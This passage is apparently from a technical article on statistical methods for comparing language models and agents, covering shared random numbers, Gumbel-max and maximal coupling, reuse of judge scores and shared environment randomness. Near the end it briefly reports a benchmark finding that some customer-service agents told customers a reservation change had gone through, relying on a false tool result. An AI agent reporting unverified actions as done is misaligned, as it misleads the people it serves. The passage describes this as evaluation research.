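Halving the shift roughly doubles N, whereas independent arms would need roughly four times as many episodes. Telling 10 percent from 11 percent would take about 780 pairs, compared with 14,700 episodes per arm without coupling. For the rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, coupling would reduce the requirement from 120,000 episodes per model to about 3,900 pairs.

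These figures are the largest possible savings, and a real comparison is unlikely to reach them. They assume that B shows the behavior whenever A does, but an update may remove the behavior from some episodes while adding it to others. A real episode also depends on thousands of random draws, and how much sharing them helps a comparison of two language models depends on how each model turns a draw into a token.

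### Keeping the draws in step

Shared draws work best when each one serves the same purpose in both runs, which simulation analysts call synchronization. A simulation gets its draws from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence that looks random. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence, but this doesn't ensure synchronization, because each request takes the next number in the sequence. If one run makes an extra request, every later draw in that run shifts by one place. The number that sets the length of a job in one run may then set an arrival time in the other.

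Kahn and Mann pointed out in 1957 that an analyst comparing two bombing strategies can't read from a single list of random numbers, because the two simulations would soon get "out of step". They suggested that if one strategy attacked more targets on the first strike, the analyst should save the extra weather draws until the other strategy needed them.

Programmers still run into the same problem. *Contextual Chain* (2026) simulated computers that share data across a network and have to recover after the network splits in two. An early version of its code drew all its random numbers from one generator. Policies that scheduled different numbers of exchanges used different numbers of draws, so they faced different message delays and losses even with the same seed. The main experiment avoided this by using separate generators.

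The usual remedy is to give each purpose its own stream, a separate sequence of random numbers with its own seed. *From Annual Throughput to Vessel Schedules* (2026), a simulation of a container port, used one stream for the arrival times of ships and another for their cargo, so an arrival model that needed more draws could not change the cargo. When the designs can't influence the workload, it is even simpler to generate the workload once per seed, save it and replay it under each policy, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends.

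The analyst also has to turn uniform draws into job lengths or waiting times in a consistent way. Inverse transform sampling converts a draw U into the value below which a fraction U of the distribution lies. For exponentially distributed waiting times with mean m, that value is −m ln(1 − U). A draw of 0.9 gives 23.0 minutes if the mean is 10 and 20.7 minutes if it is 9, so a long wait in one system is also a long wait in the other. The method uses exactly one draw per value, and larger draws always give larger values. Some faster methods propose values and reject some of them, so they use an unpredictable number of draws, which makes synchronization harder.

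L'Ecuyer and Buist (2006), in *Variance Reduction in the Simulation of Call Centers*, measured how much synchronization adds. They simulated 10,000 days at a call center to estimate how many more calls per day would wait less than 20 seconds if the average call were slightly shorter. Their synchronized version used separate random number streams for how busy the day was, the gaps between calls, the length of calls and the patience of callers. The table gives the variance of the daily difference.

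| Reduction in call length | Independent draws | Shared draws, one stream | Shared draws, synchronized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,680 | 11,036 | 9,307 |
| 1% | 160,486 | 2,417 | 122 |
| 0.1% | 157,745 | 1,979 | 5 |

Synchronization added little to the gain from sharing a seed when the change was largest. For the smallest change, a shared seed alone reduced the variance about 80-fold, while synchronized draws reduced it more than 30,000-fold. L'Ecuyer and Buist think the shared seed alone worked as well as it did partly because the runs stayed synchronized for a while. The program also drew the day's busyness first, so both runs always shared that important draw.

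Even with separate streams, the modeler had to decide whether to draw values that a run might not use. A caller might hang up in one run but get an answer in the other, so only one of the runs would need a length for that call. The best results came from drawing a length and a patience for every caller and discarding whatever a run didn't use. Every call then took exactly three draws, so in this model even a single stream kept the runs synchronized. For the smallest change, the variance was 5 with this method and 81 when values were drawn only as needed. L'Ecuyer and Buist warn that drawing only as needed can work better in similar systems, and they advise trying both.

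### Computing each draw from the event

Separate streams become hard to manage in agent-based models of disease, where the "agents" are simulated people who meet, infect one another and recover by rules the modeler wrote. If a vaccine prevents one infection, the simulation also skips the draws that infection would have used, such as those for the length of the illness and further infections. Every later draw in those streams then goes to a different event than it would have without the vaccine.

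*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulation of two people who have no contact with each other. The program draws a random number to decide whether person 1 is infected, draws another for the incubation time only if so, and then does the same for person 2. Suppose each person has a 30 percent risk of infection, a vaccine halves person 1's risk, and the generator produces 0.22, 0.71 and 0.18.

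- **Without the vaccine:** 0.22 is below 0.30, so person 1 is infected and 0.71 sets the incubation time. Person 2 gets 0.18 and is infected too.
- **With the vaccine:** 0.22 is above 0.15, so person 1 stays healthy and needs no incubation time. Person 2 gets 0.71 and stays healthy.

The vaccine seems to have protected person 2, although nothing in the model connects the two people. This error averages out over many seeds, so the estimated average effect is still correct, but the error adds noise and makes the result for any one person meaningless.

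Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each draw from the identity of the event. The program passes the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", to a function that scrambles them into a number between 0 and 1. The same seed and label always give the same number, and different labels give numbers that behave like independent draws. If the label for person 2's infection gives 0.18, person 2 is infected in both runs. The vaccinated run never uses the number for person 1's incubation time, and skipping it doesn't change any other draw.

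Even with two people, the variance of the difference in cases is 0.76 with independent draws, 0.19 with a shared seed and 0.13 with draws computed from labels. One generator that Buffalo and colleagues suggest takes about twice as long per draw as a widely used conventional generator, and another is slightly faster than the conventional one. Computing complicated labels takes extra time, however.

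The modeler has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Suppose a nurse is absent in one run and a colleague examines the patient instead. The patient's infection draw stays the same if its label names the patient and the appointment, but changes if the label names the patient and the nurse. Buffalo and colleagues consider either choice coherent, but the two choices answer different questions. Only the first treats the nurses as interchangeable once the model has accounted for their known differences.

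Labels also have to be specific enough. If a label for daily infection draws leaves out the date, a person gets the same draw every day, which amounts to a fixed lifelong susceptibility. A label shouldn't include anything the treatment changes, such as the current number of cases, because the draws would then differ between runs whenever that number did.

A modeler can test the labels by adding a placebo vaccine, which requires extra draws but changes no one's risk. If the runs with and without the placebo differ, some events are getting the wrong draws. But identical results don't prove that the labels are right.

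*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) tested matched draws in models of severe bleeding after childbirth, vaccination against a simple infectious disease, and male circumcision to prevent HIV. Matching greatly reduced the number of simulations needed for some comparisons but helped less in others. Even with perfect matching, preventing one early infection can change who is infectious weeks later, and the two simulated epidemics may then have fewer and fewer events in common.

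## Sharing the sampling noise of two language models

A language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. A separate program called the sampler then uses random numbers to select the next token. Two models can share sampling noise if their samplers receive the same random numbers. How often the models then select the same token depends on the rule the samplers follow.

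### Three rules for one token

Suppose the first token of an agent's next action can only be "ask", "read" or "search". Arm A gives "ask" a probability of 50 percent, "read" 30 percent and "search" 20 percent. Arm B, the updated model, gives them 40, 30 and 30 percent. If the two arms sample independently, they select the same token 35 percent of the time.

Inverse transform sampling, the usual method for generating waiting times in simulations, needs only one uniform draw U. The sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and selects the one on which U falls. Suppose that in arm A, "ask" covers 0 to 0.5, "read" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "search" covers the rest, while in arm B the boundaries are at 0.4 and 0.7. If both arms use the same U, they agree when it is below 0.4, between 0.5 and 0.7, or above 0.8, which happens 80 percent of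 the time. Agreement rises to 90 percent if "search" is placed in the middle, because "read" then covers the same stretch of the line in both arms.

Under the Gumbel-max rule, the sampler draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the natural logarithm of its token's probability and selects the token with the largest total. Suppose both arms use draws of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 for "ask", "read" and "search". The totals are −0.59, −0.30 and −1.31 for arm A and −0.82, −0.30 and −0.90 for arm B, so both select "read". With draws of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.9, arm A selects "ask" and arm B selects "search".

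Each arm still selects each token with its correct probability, p. A Gumbel number equals −ln E, where E is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of 1, so the token with the largest total, ln p − ln E, is the one with the smallest E/p. E/p is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate p. The chance that a token has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is p because the rates add up to 1.

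Both arms select token j if it wins both races. Every other token i must then have a waiting time longer than j's by a factor of at least max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ), where p and q are the probabilities in the two arms. The chance of this is 1 divided by the sum of these maxima over all tokens, including j itself. Adding up the chances for every token that both arms can select gives the formula that Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove:

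P(same token) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ).

In the example, the terms for "ask", "read" and "search" are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.20, so the arms agree 87 percent of the time.

Maximal coupling makes the two arms agree as often as possible. Arm A draws a token as usual. Arm B copies it with probability min(1, q/p), where p and q are the token's probabilities in A and B. Otherwise, B draws from the tokens that are more likely in B than in A, in proportion to the excess. Here B always copies "read" and "search" but copies "ask" only 80 percent of the time, and it replaces the rest with "search". The arms therefore disagree in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of cases. This minimum equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

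| Rule | Chance of the same token | Can each arm draw without the other's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 35% | Yes |
| Inverse transform | 80% or 90%, depending on token order | Yes |
| Gumbel-max | 87% | Yes |
| Maximal coupling | 90% | No |

Gumbel-max often comes close to the highest possible agreement. Daliri and colleagues prove that at total variation distance d, the two models' samples agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), or 82 percent in this example. No method that draws each model's sample without using the other's probabilities can guarantee more for every pair of distributions. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proves that maximal coupling produces agreement at most twice as often as Gumbel-max.

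Inverse transform sampling has no such guarantee, and it can work badly with a realistic vocabulary. Moving a little probability from one token to another shifts the boundaries of every token between them on the line. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulated pairs of artificial distributions at a total variation distance of 0.18, with vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens. Maximal coupling agreed 82 percent of the time at every vocabulary size, while inverse transform sampling ranged from 63 percent down to 0.4 percent. By the bound above, Gumbel-max agrees at least 69 percent of the time at that distance, whatever the vocabulary. Mahale did not test real language models, whose probabilities may be concentrated on fewer tokens.

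### Giving both models the same seed

Evaluators may already have a Gumbel-max sampler in vLLM, a program for running language models, as Ali (2026) describes in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. When a request comes with a seed, vLLM draws an exponential random number for each token in the vocabulary at every step. It then divides each token's probability by its number and selects the token with the largest result, which is the race described above. Each seeded request has its own random number generator, so its draws don't depend on which other requests the server is handling. Sending the same prompt and seed to two models with the same vocabulary therefore couples them.

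The two arms should share a seed on each task, but different tasks need different seeds. Ali ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through a set of multiple-choice questions 100 times, with one seed for all the questions in each pass. When the noise favored the letter B, it favored B on every question. The shares of A, B, C and D answers varied 11.8 times as much between passes as they would have if the questions were independent. With a separate seed for every answer, the ratio was 1.03.

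This dependence is easy to miss. In Ali's run, a pass that favored B gained on questions where B was correct and lost on the others, so the number of correct answers varied no more than usual. In a paired comparison, using the same seed for every task would make the differences on separate tasks depend on the same draws, which would invalidate the usual standard error. The evaluator can avoid this by computing each seed from the task's name and the repeat number, but not the arm's name.

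### What shared draws save on test questions

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out when shared draws make a comparison more precise and measured how many runs they save. In their motivating example, an evaluator unknowingly compares two copies of one model. With independent draws, the copies often give different answers, and the evaluator may need many runs to conclude that they are equally accurate. With shared draws, the two copies give identical answers.

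For a fixed prompt, the variances of the difference under the two designs are related by

Var(B − A) with independent draws = Var(B − A) with shared draws + 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is the one that the shared draws create. Sharing therefore helps if the models tend to succeed or fail under the same noise. As with any coupling, the average difference itself doesn't change.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues state this formula for randomly chosen prompts and use the total covariance between the scores. This overstates the gain from sharing draws, because some of that covariance comes from giving both models the same prompts, which happens with or without shared draws. For example, if two identical models always give the same answer to a given prompt, the difference between their scores is zero under either design, yet the scores have positive covariance across prompts. The correct formula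 uses the covariance on each prompt, averaged over prompts. The experiments are unaffected because they measured covariance prompt by prompt.

Shared draws reduce the sampling part of the paired variance but do not change the task part. In the running example, the task part was 0.008 and the sampling part was 0.090. If shared draws gave the arms a correlation of 0.5 on a fixed task, the sampling part would fall to 0.045, and detecting the 2-point shift would take about 1,040 pairs of episodes instead of 1,925. Running every task twice would reduce the variance by the same amount.

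Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing reduces the variance in two simple settings:

- **Two possible answers:** each answer is a single token, both models give both tokens some probability, and the sampler never switches to a token whose probability rose less in proportion. Gumbel-max meets this last condition, which they call counterfactual stability. The model more likely to be right is then right whenever the other is, so disagreement is as low as it can be.
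- **Any one-token answer:** exactly one token is correct, both models give every token some probability, both use Gumbel-max, and their probabilities are close enough. The proof shows that some threshold for "close enough" exists but doesn't give its value.

The earlier result about draws that push both systems in the same direction suggests that the two models don't need to be similar. Suppose an answer is one token and some set of tokens counts as the behavior. Raising the Gumbel number of a token in that set can only make either model more likely to show the behavior, and raising any other number can only make it less likely. The covariance therefore can't be negative, however different the models are. This argument fails for longer answers, because the same first word may lead one model toward the behavior and the other away from it.

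An evaluator who can read the token probabilities doesn't need to sample one-token answers, because the probabilities give the exact rates. Sampling is necessary when the behavior depends on a long series of tokens, and neither proof covers that case.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested both short and long answers. They first compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on MMLU's multiple-choice questions about college computer science. Each model answered every question ten times with a single letter, at a temperature of 0.7. Estimating the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 points took 40 percent fewer samples with shared draws than with independent draws. The saving reached 75 percent for sufficiently similar models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama and its quantized versions, which store the same weights with fewer bits.

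Both designs gave the models the same questions, so these savings are in addition to the gain from pairing. A 75 percent saving means that shared draws removed three quarters of the variance that remained after pairing.

Results were more mixed on HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit version were again positively correlated, and comparing them took fewer samples. Other pairs had correlations near or below zero, and comparing them took about as many samples as with independent draws. Shared draws behave much like independent ones when two models are very different.

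The table gives results for eight Qwen models, which form 28 pairs. The models include quantized versions, a distilled model and one from a later generation.

| Test | Required answer | Pairs for which shared draws saved at least 10% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, college computer science | One letter | about 40% |
| GSM8K | One number | about 61% |
| HumanEval | A complete function | about 32% |

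Most pairs thus gained less than 10 percent on two of the three tests, even when both models came from the same family. The fewest pairs benefited on the test with the longest answers, though the tests also differ in other ways.

### Why win rates change

Shared draws don't change the difference between two models' average scores, but they can change the win rate, which is the fraction of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer. This is because the win rate depends on how the evaluator pairs good and bad answers.

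Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad answer, and two models give the good one with probabilities of 40 and 50 percent. With independent draws, the weaker model wins when it gives the good answer and the other doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the time. The stronger model wins 30 percent of the time. With shared Gumbel-max draws, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10 percent of the time. The stronger model leads by 10 points in both cases, but sharing the draws turns many wins on each side into ties.

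With three or more models, this can reverse a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts. The table adds each model's average accuracy.

| | Good answer, prompt 1 | Good answer, prompt 2 | Average accuracy | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.25% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.25% |
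| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3% |

Each win rate averages over two opponents and two prompts. With independent draws, Model 1 wins on the first prompt with probability 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 against Model 2 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 against Model 3. On the second prompt it wins whenever its opponent fails, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11. These four probabilities average 15.5 percent, the lowest win rate of the three models. With shared draws, Model 1 never wins on the first prompt but keeps its wins on the second, so its win rate is 0.21/4 = 5.25 percent, the highest of the three.

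Independent draws rank Model 1 last, although it is the most accurate, because lucky wins are most common on prompts that a model gets right about half the time. Subtracting losses from wins corrects the ranking to 1, 3, 2. Because each answer is either good or bad, this difference equals the difference in accuracy under either design. If a judge uses more than two levels of quality, wins minus losses can depend on how the draws are related.

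Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a similar effect with real models. Six Llama models answered each of 500 questions from users of a public chatbot site ten times, and GPT-4o judged every pair of answers. With independent draws, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 38.6 percent and its 8-bit version 38.3 percent, too close to separate, so they tied for first place. With shared draws, the rates were 36.7 and 35.6 percent, and the original model ranked first alone.

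The gap grew from 0.4 to 1.1 points, but greater precision doesn't explain the change, because the error bars were 0.2 points wide on each side in both designs. The number of ties between the two models rose by 24 percent, and the win rate changed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that an advantage under independent draws may partly reflect luck. But independent draws are more suitable if the evaluator wants to know how often a user who asks both models separately would prefer one model's answer.

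### Coupling whole responses and reusing judge scores

An evaluator can apply maximal coupling to a whole response instead of one token at a time. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called Independent Star, which links a base model to several updated versions. The base model writes a response, and the evaluator computes the probability of that response under each updated model. Each updated model copies the response with probability min(1, the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the base model). Otherwise, the updated model draws a new response from those that are more likely under it than under the base model.

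To get such a response, the updated model generates new ones until the evaluator accepts one, which happens on each attempt with probability 1 − min(1, the base model's probability of the response divided by the updated model's). If the total variation distance between the models' distributions over whole responses is d, this step occurs with probability d and takes 1/d attempts on average. The updated model therefore generates an average of one response per draw, the same as with independent sampling. Copying reduces the variance and makes many responses identical, but it doesn't by itself reduce the amount of text that the models generate.

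Identical responses save judge calls. Suppose a base model and three updates all write the same response. Scoring each separately takes four judge calls, while reusing the first score takes only one. If the evaluator wants only the differences from the base model, no calls are needed, because the score cancels regardless of its value. Zhang and colleagues' method for finding these cancellations is called Contrast-Aware Feedback Acquisition, or CAFA. It adds up how much each distinct response contributes to the requested differences and sends the judge only the responses whose total contribution isn't zero.

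CAFA reproduces the result of full scoring exactly, but how much scoring it saves depends on what the evaluator reports. A score may cancel from the average difference and still be needed for the standard error. For example, if the base and updated models write responses X and Y on one draw and Y and X on the next, the two differences cancel in the average, but their spread depends on both scores. If the evaluator also wants the base model's own average score, CAFA saves nothing beyond ordinary reuse, and behavioral evaluations usually report each arm's rate as well as the shift.

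Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on lightly updated models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, CAFA with Independent Star removed 55.8 percent of the judge calls that remained after reuse, and for SmolLM2-1.7B it removed 90.1 percent. These figures fell to 4.4 and 39.7 percent when the models shared draws token by token, and to almost zero with independent draws.

They then compared a base model with three checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each of three reinforcement learning runs. The table gives results for 16 draws on each of 128 prompts. The third column shows the fraction of draws an evaluator could omit at the same precision, calculated from the reduction in standard error.

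| Sampling method | Standard error, relative to independent draws | Equivalent saving in draws | Responses sent to the judge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | none | 8,170 | $2.29 |
| Shared draws, token by token | 0.83–0.88 | 23–32% | 7,853 | $2.24 |
| Independent Star | 0.72–0.77 | 40–49% | 5,424 | $2.02 |
| Tree of maximal couplings | 0.73–0.82 | 32–46% | 4,950 | $2.04 |

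At the same number of draws, Independent Star with CAFA cut costs by only 9 to 15 percent. The larger saving came from needing fewer draws. To reach a standard error of 0.04 points on the judge's 10-point scale, the independent design needed 16 draws per prompt and Independent Star needed eight, which reduced the total cost by 46 to 51 percent.

Most of the reduction in judge calls also came from the coupling. With Independent Star, reusing scores for identical responses cut the number from 8,170 to about 5,610, and CAFA removed fewer than 200 more. CAFA helped more when the evaluator asked only about the earliest checkpoint, reducing total cost by 21 to 27 percent.

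These savings shrink as training moves a model away from its starting point. For a comparison with the base model alone, CAFA removed 60 to 80 percent of the remaining judge calls at training step 10, but only 6 to 7 percent at step 250. The standard errors leave out variation from the choice of prompts and from the judge's inconsistency, because Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and saved the judge's first score for each response.

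The tree in the table's last row comes from *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026). With three or more models, it may be impossible to couple every pair maximally at once. Suppose model A selects token 1 or 2 with equal probability, B selects 2 or 3, and C selects 1 or 3. Each pair has one token in common and can agree at most half the time. For all three pairs to reach that maximum, whenever one model selects a token, the other model that can select it must do so too. If A selects 2, B must also select 2. C then can't select 3, because B didn't, so C must select 1. But then A must also select 1, which contradicts its selecting 2.

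Wen avoids this by linking the models in a tree, a network without loops, and coupling only linked pairs. When linked models take the same action in the same situation, they share one judge score or user reaction. Each round needs exactly one score plus one more for each link on which the models disagree. A star with the current model at its center suits comparisons against that model. A tree that links the most similar models can require fewer scores when the candidates form clusters.

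Wen tested the method on RewardBench, where 12 models choose between a good and a bad answer, and MMLU-Pro, where three small models answered under two prompts each. The method needed about 80 percent as many scores as separate tests on RewardBench and about 40 percent as many on MMLU-Pro. With the same number of scores and a tree that linked similar models, the variance of a typical comparison was about 67 percent lower than with independent tests on RewardBench and about 31 percent lower on MMLU-Pro. But each model's answer to a given question never varied, so the results don't show how well the method handles sampling noise. The independent tests also drew separate questions for each model, so an evaluator could get some of the gain just by giving every model the same questions.

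Making fewer judge calls matters most when judging is expensive, as with human experts. In an agent evaluation, running an episode may cost far more than automatically checking its result. The evaluator then benefits mainly from the lower variance, which reduces the number of episodes needed.

### What access is needed, and when it pays

To share draws, an evaluator must either control the sampler or have access to the probability of every possible next token and do the sampling. Anyone running an open-weight model can do both. For a closed model, the developer can use the method internally or, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest, give a testing platform access to the probabilities. With Gumbel-max, two organizations could couple their models by each sampling their own with the same seed, without showing each other any probabilities. Maximal coupling requires both models' probabilities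 for the same text.

Whole-response methods also require that the evaluator can reject a response without consequences. In Wen's setting, this means discarding a proposed action before it has any effect. An agent that sends emails or edits files would need an environment that the evaluator can reset.

The models also have to share a vocabulary, so that each random number belongs to the same token in both. Versions of one model usually share one. Small differences are manageable. Mistral-7B version 0.3 has 768 more tokens than its predecessors, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues sampled from the larger vocabulary and gave the extra tokens zero probability in the older models. Models with unrelated vocabularies are harder to couple. Researchers can convert both into models that predict one character at a time, but current conversion methods are approximate and might change which model does better.

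Wang calls fixing the seed brittle, says it works only when the two models are identical, and recommends averaging repeated runs instead, which works for any pair. The measurements support this view for very different models, but sharing noise can still help when the weights are similar but not identical. Comparing quantized versions of one model took up to 75 percent fewer samples. Token-by-token sharing alone lowered standard errors by 12 to 17 percent in comparisons between models from Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs and their starting point.

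An evaluator can combine averaging with shared seeds by running each task several times, using a new seed for each repeat and giving both models the same seed within a repeat. If the models are too different, sharing seeds makes no difference, but averaging still reduces the noise. Using the same seed for every repeat would be a mistake, because a model should give the same answer under identical conditions.

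A pilot can show whether sharing sampling noise is worthwhile for a particular pair of agents. The evaluator runs both agents several times on each task with shared seeds, then compares the variance of their score difference when episodes are paired by seed with the variance when the same episodes are paired across different seeds. The published gains come from models with at most about 8 billion parameters and from answers much shorter than an agent episode. During an episode, the two agents may soon write different text even when their seeds match.

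## Sharing the randomness of the agent's environment

Some of the randomness in an episode comes from the agent's environment, for example when a tool times out. An evaluator who runs the environment can often make these random events the same in both arms. This requires no access to token probabilities and no shared vocabulary, so it also works for closed models and for models from different developers.

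### What both arms can share

| Source of chance | How to share it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Build both worlds from one seed, or load one saved copy | Everything that follows from the agents' actions |
| Tool failures | Compute each failure from a shared seed and a label for the call | Which calls the agents make |
| Search results | Save each response and reuse it | Queries that only one agent sends |
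| Simulated user | Use the same model, instructions and traits | Replies to different messages |
| Grading | Use the same judge and instructions | How the judge reads different transcripts |

Simulated worlds are the easiest case, because one seed can set both the starting state and later events. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which language models make decisions. Its main comparisons used the same ten seeds in every condition, so paired runs shared the random streams behind incidents, noise and market movements. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) also reused seeds across conditions, in a simulated tourist town of 100 agents, to compare two ordinary weeks with two weeks that included a temporary 14-fold surge in visitors. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) used paired seeds to compare its agent design with six alternatives.

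*MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of whether Minecraft agents learn from experience, used one world for every run and varied only the agent's seed, with the same five seeds in every condition. Using one world removes the variation between worlds, but the results then apply only to that world. An evaluator who wants to generalize to other worlds should draw a new world for each pair and use it for both runs in the pair.

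An evaluator can record web search responses and reuse them. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, stores each response under its query, settings and date limit, and contacts the search engine only if nothing stored matches. Two arms that send the same query therefore get the same results, even weeks apart, but a slightly reworded query triggers a new search. *OWE-Bench* (2026) restricts searches to material from before a set date. This keeps out nearly all later content but doesn't restore the old ranking, and its search slightly favored papers and software that became prominent afterward. If the evaluator must use a live service, alternating runs of the two arms makes an outage or index update about equally likely to affect either one.

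For tool failures, a shared seed isn't enough if the agents make different numbers of calls. The remedy is to compute each draw from a label for the event, as Buffalo and colleagues do for disease models. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, labels a call by the tool, the record it concerns and how many times the agent has made that request. The label leaves out free text, so an agent can't avoid a failure by rewording its request. Resetting the generator before every step, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) did in one set of replays, is cruder because each step starts with the same numbers.

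As with sampling seeds, the label must not include the arm. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares five ways of recovering from tool failures and describes the faults as matched across methods, but it lists the method among the inputs to each fault's seed. If the code follows that description, each method drew its own faults, and the runs shared only their tasks. An evaluator can catch this mistake by logging the draws and checking that identical calls in the two arms got the same draws.

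*ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, adds a broader check by recording a fingerprint of each run's code, schedule of changes and seed, and comparing only runs whose fingerprints match. The fingerprint doesn't cover the servers that run the model, so the model's output still varies.

Randomness in grading is harder to share between arms. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge grade the same transcripts three times, and the success rates of two models had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Across three complete reruns, with somewhat different settings, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but the judge may account for much of the variation between reruns. Using the same judge seed in both arms may not help, because the judge reads different transcripts in each arm. Averaging several grades of each transcript is more reliable.

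### Shared draws and identical observations

A draw is exogenous if its value doesn't depend on what the agent does. For example, whether the first request for order 17 fails can be an exogenous draw, but whether the agent sees an error at step six depends on its actions. If two agents share a draw that makes the first request for order 17 fail, one may request the order, see the error and try again, while the other solves the task without opening the order.

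Like any coupling, sharing exogenous draws leaves each arm's behavior rate unchanged, but forcing both agents to see the same observations changes it. If the evaluator fed agent B the tool outputs from agent A's episode, B might read a confirmation for a refund it never issued. Its behavior would then be weak evidence of how it acts in the real environment.

The same fault can give agents very different information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) inserted false tool results into 1,191 customer-service episodes. In one type of fault, the tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it hadn't. Agents could discover this by rereading the reservation, but some did so only after telling the customer that the change had gone through, and others never did. Across all fault types, agents relied on the false result in 44 episodes where evidence against it appeared at some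 point. The evidence came before the agent first used the false result in 17 of these episodes and afterward in 27.

An evaluator who wants to know how often agents ignore contrary evidence is safer comparing the two arms' rates over all episodes with the fault and reporting the timing of the evidence separately. If the evaluator kept only the episodes in which the evidence arrived in time, the two arms would no longer be comparable, because the agents' own choices determine which episodes those are.

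If the question requires identical histories, the evaluator can copy one up to a chosen point. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save the conversation, tools, simulated user and random seed before each user message, then resume from there with a different message. They use this to find failures, but two arms could start from the same saved state. The comparison would then cover only what happens after that point, and one agent might start from a history it would rarely have produced itself.

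### The luck share

The benefit of sharing the environment depends on how much of the score's variance it causes. For one agent on a fixed task, call all the environment's draws in an episode the schedule, ω. Let p(ω) be the agent's behavior rate under that schedule, averaged over the model's own random choices. The variance of the score, σ², then has two parts:

σ² = Var[p(ω)] + average of p(ω)(1 − p(ω)).

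The first part comes from differences between schedules and the second from variation under the same schedule. Sakib defines the luck share as the first part divided by the total:

λ = Var[p(ω)] / σ².

If two episodes of this agent share a schedule, the covariance of their scores is Var[p(ω)], so their correlation is λ. By the earlier formula for two scores with equal variance,

Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − λ).

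Sharing the environment's draws therefore multiplies the variance of the contrast by one minus the luck share. The remaining variance is not due to the model alone, because the same fault can have different effects depending on what the agent did.

Sakib proves this for two episodes of the same agent. For two different agents, the covariance is Cov(pA(ω), pB(ω)), and the formula holds exactly if both agents' rates vary with the schedule in the same way. Otherwise, the fraction of variance removed is at most the average of the two luck shares, weighted by each arm's variance. Sharing increases the variance if the faults that provoke the behavior in one agent tend to suppress it in the other.

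In the running example, the paired variance has a task part of 0.008 and a sampling part of 0.090. If the luck share is 0.35 and the two agents react alike, sharing the environment's randomness reduces the sampling part to 0.0585, and detecting the 2-point shift takes about 1,300 pairs instead of 1,925.

### Estimating it from a table

Researchers can estimate the luck share in a pilot by running one agent several times under each of several schedules. In the table, 1 means the agent showed the behavior in that episode.

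| Schedule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. **Variation within schedules.** The sample variances of the four rows are 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0, so their average, W, is 0.125.
2. **Variation between schedules.** The sample variance of the four rates, B, is also 0.125. Some of this is chance, because each rate comes from only four runs. That chance part is W/4, or 0.031, which leaves 0.094 for the environment.
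3. **Luck share.** The estimate is 0.094/(0.094 + 0.125), or 0.43.

With M runs per schedule, the general formula is

λ = (B − W/M) / (B − W/M + W).

In this example, sharing schedules would reduce the variance of a contrast from 0.44 to 0.25.

Sixteen episodes are far too few for a reliable estimate. Sakib used eight schedules and eight runs on each of 16 tasks, then averaged the estimates. Sakib sets negative values of B − W/M to zero, so the estimate averages about 0.03 even if the environment has no effect.

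If the pilot includes both arms, the covariance between their rates across schedules directly estimates how much sharing schedules will reduce the variance. This estimate needs no correction for chance, because the two agents' own sampling errors are independent.

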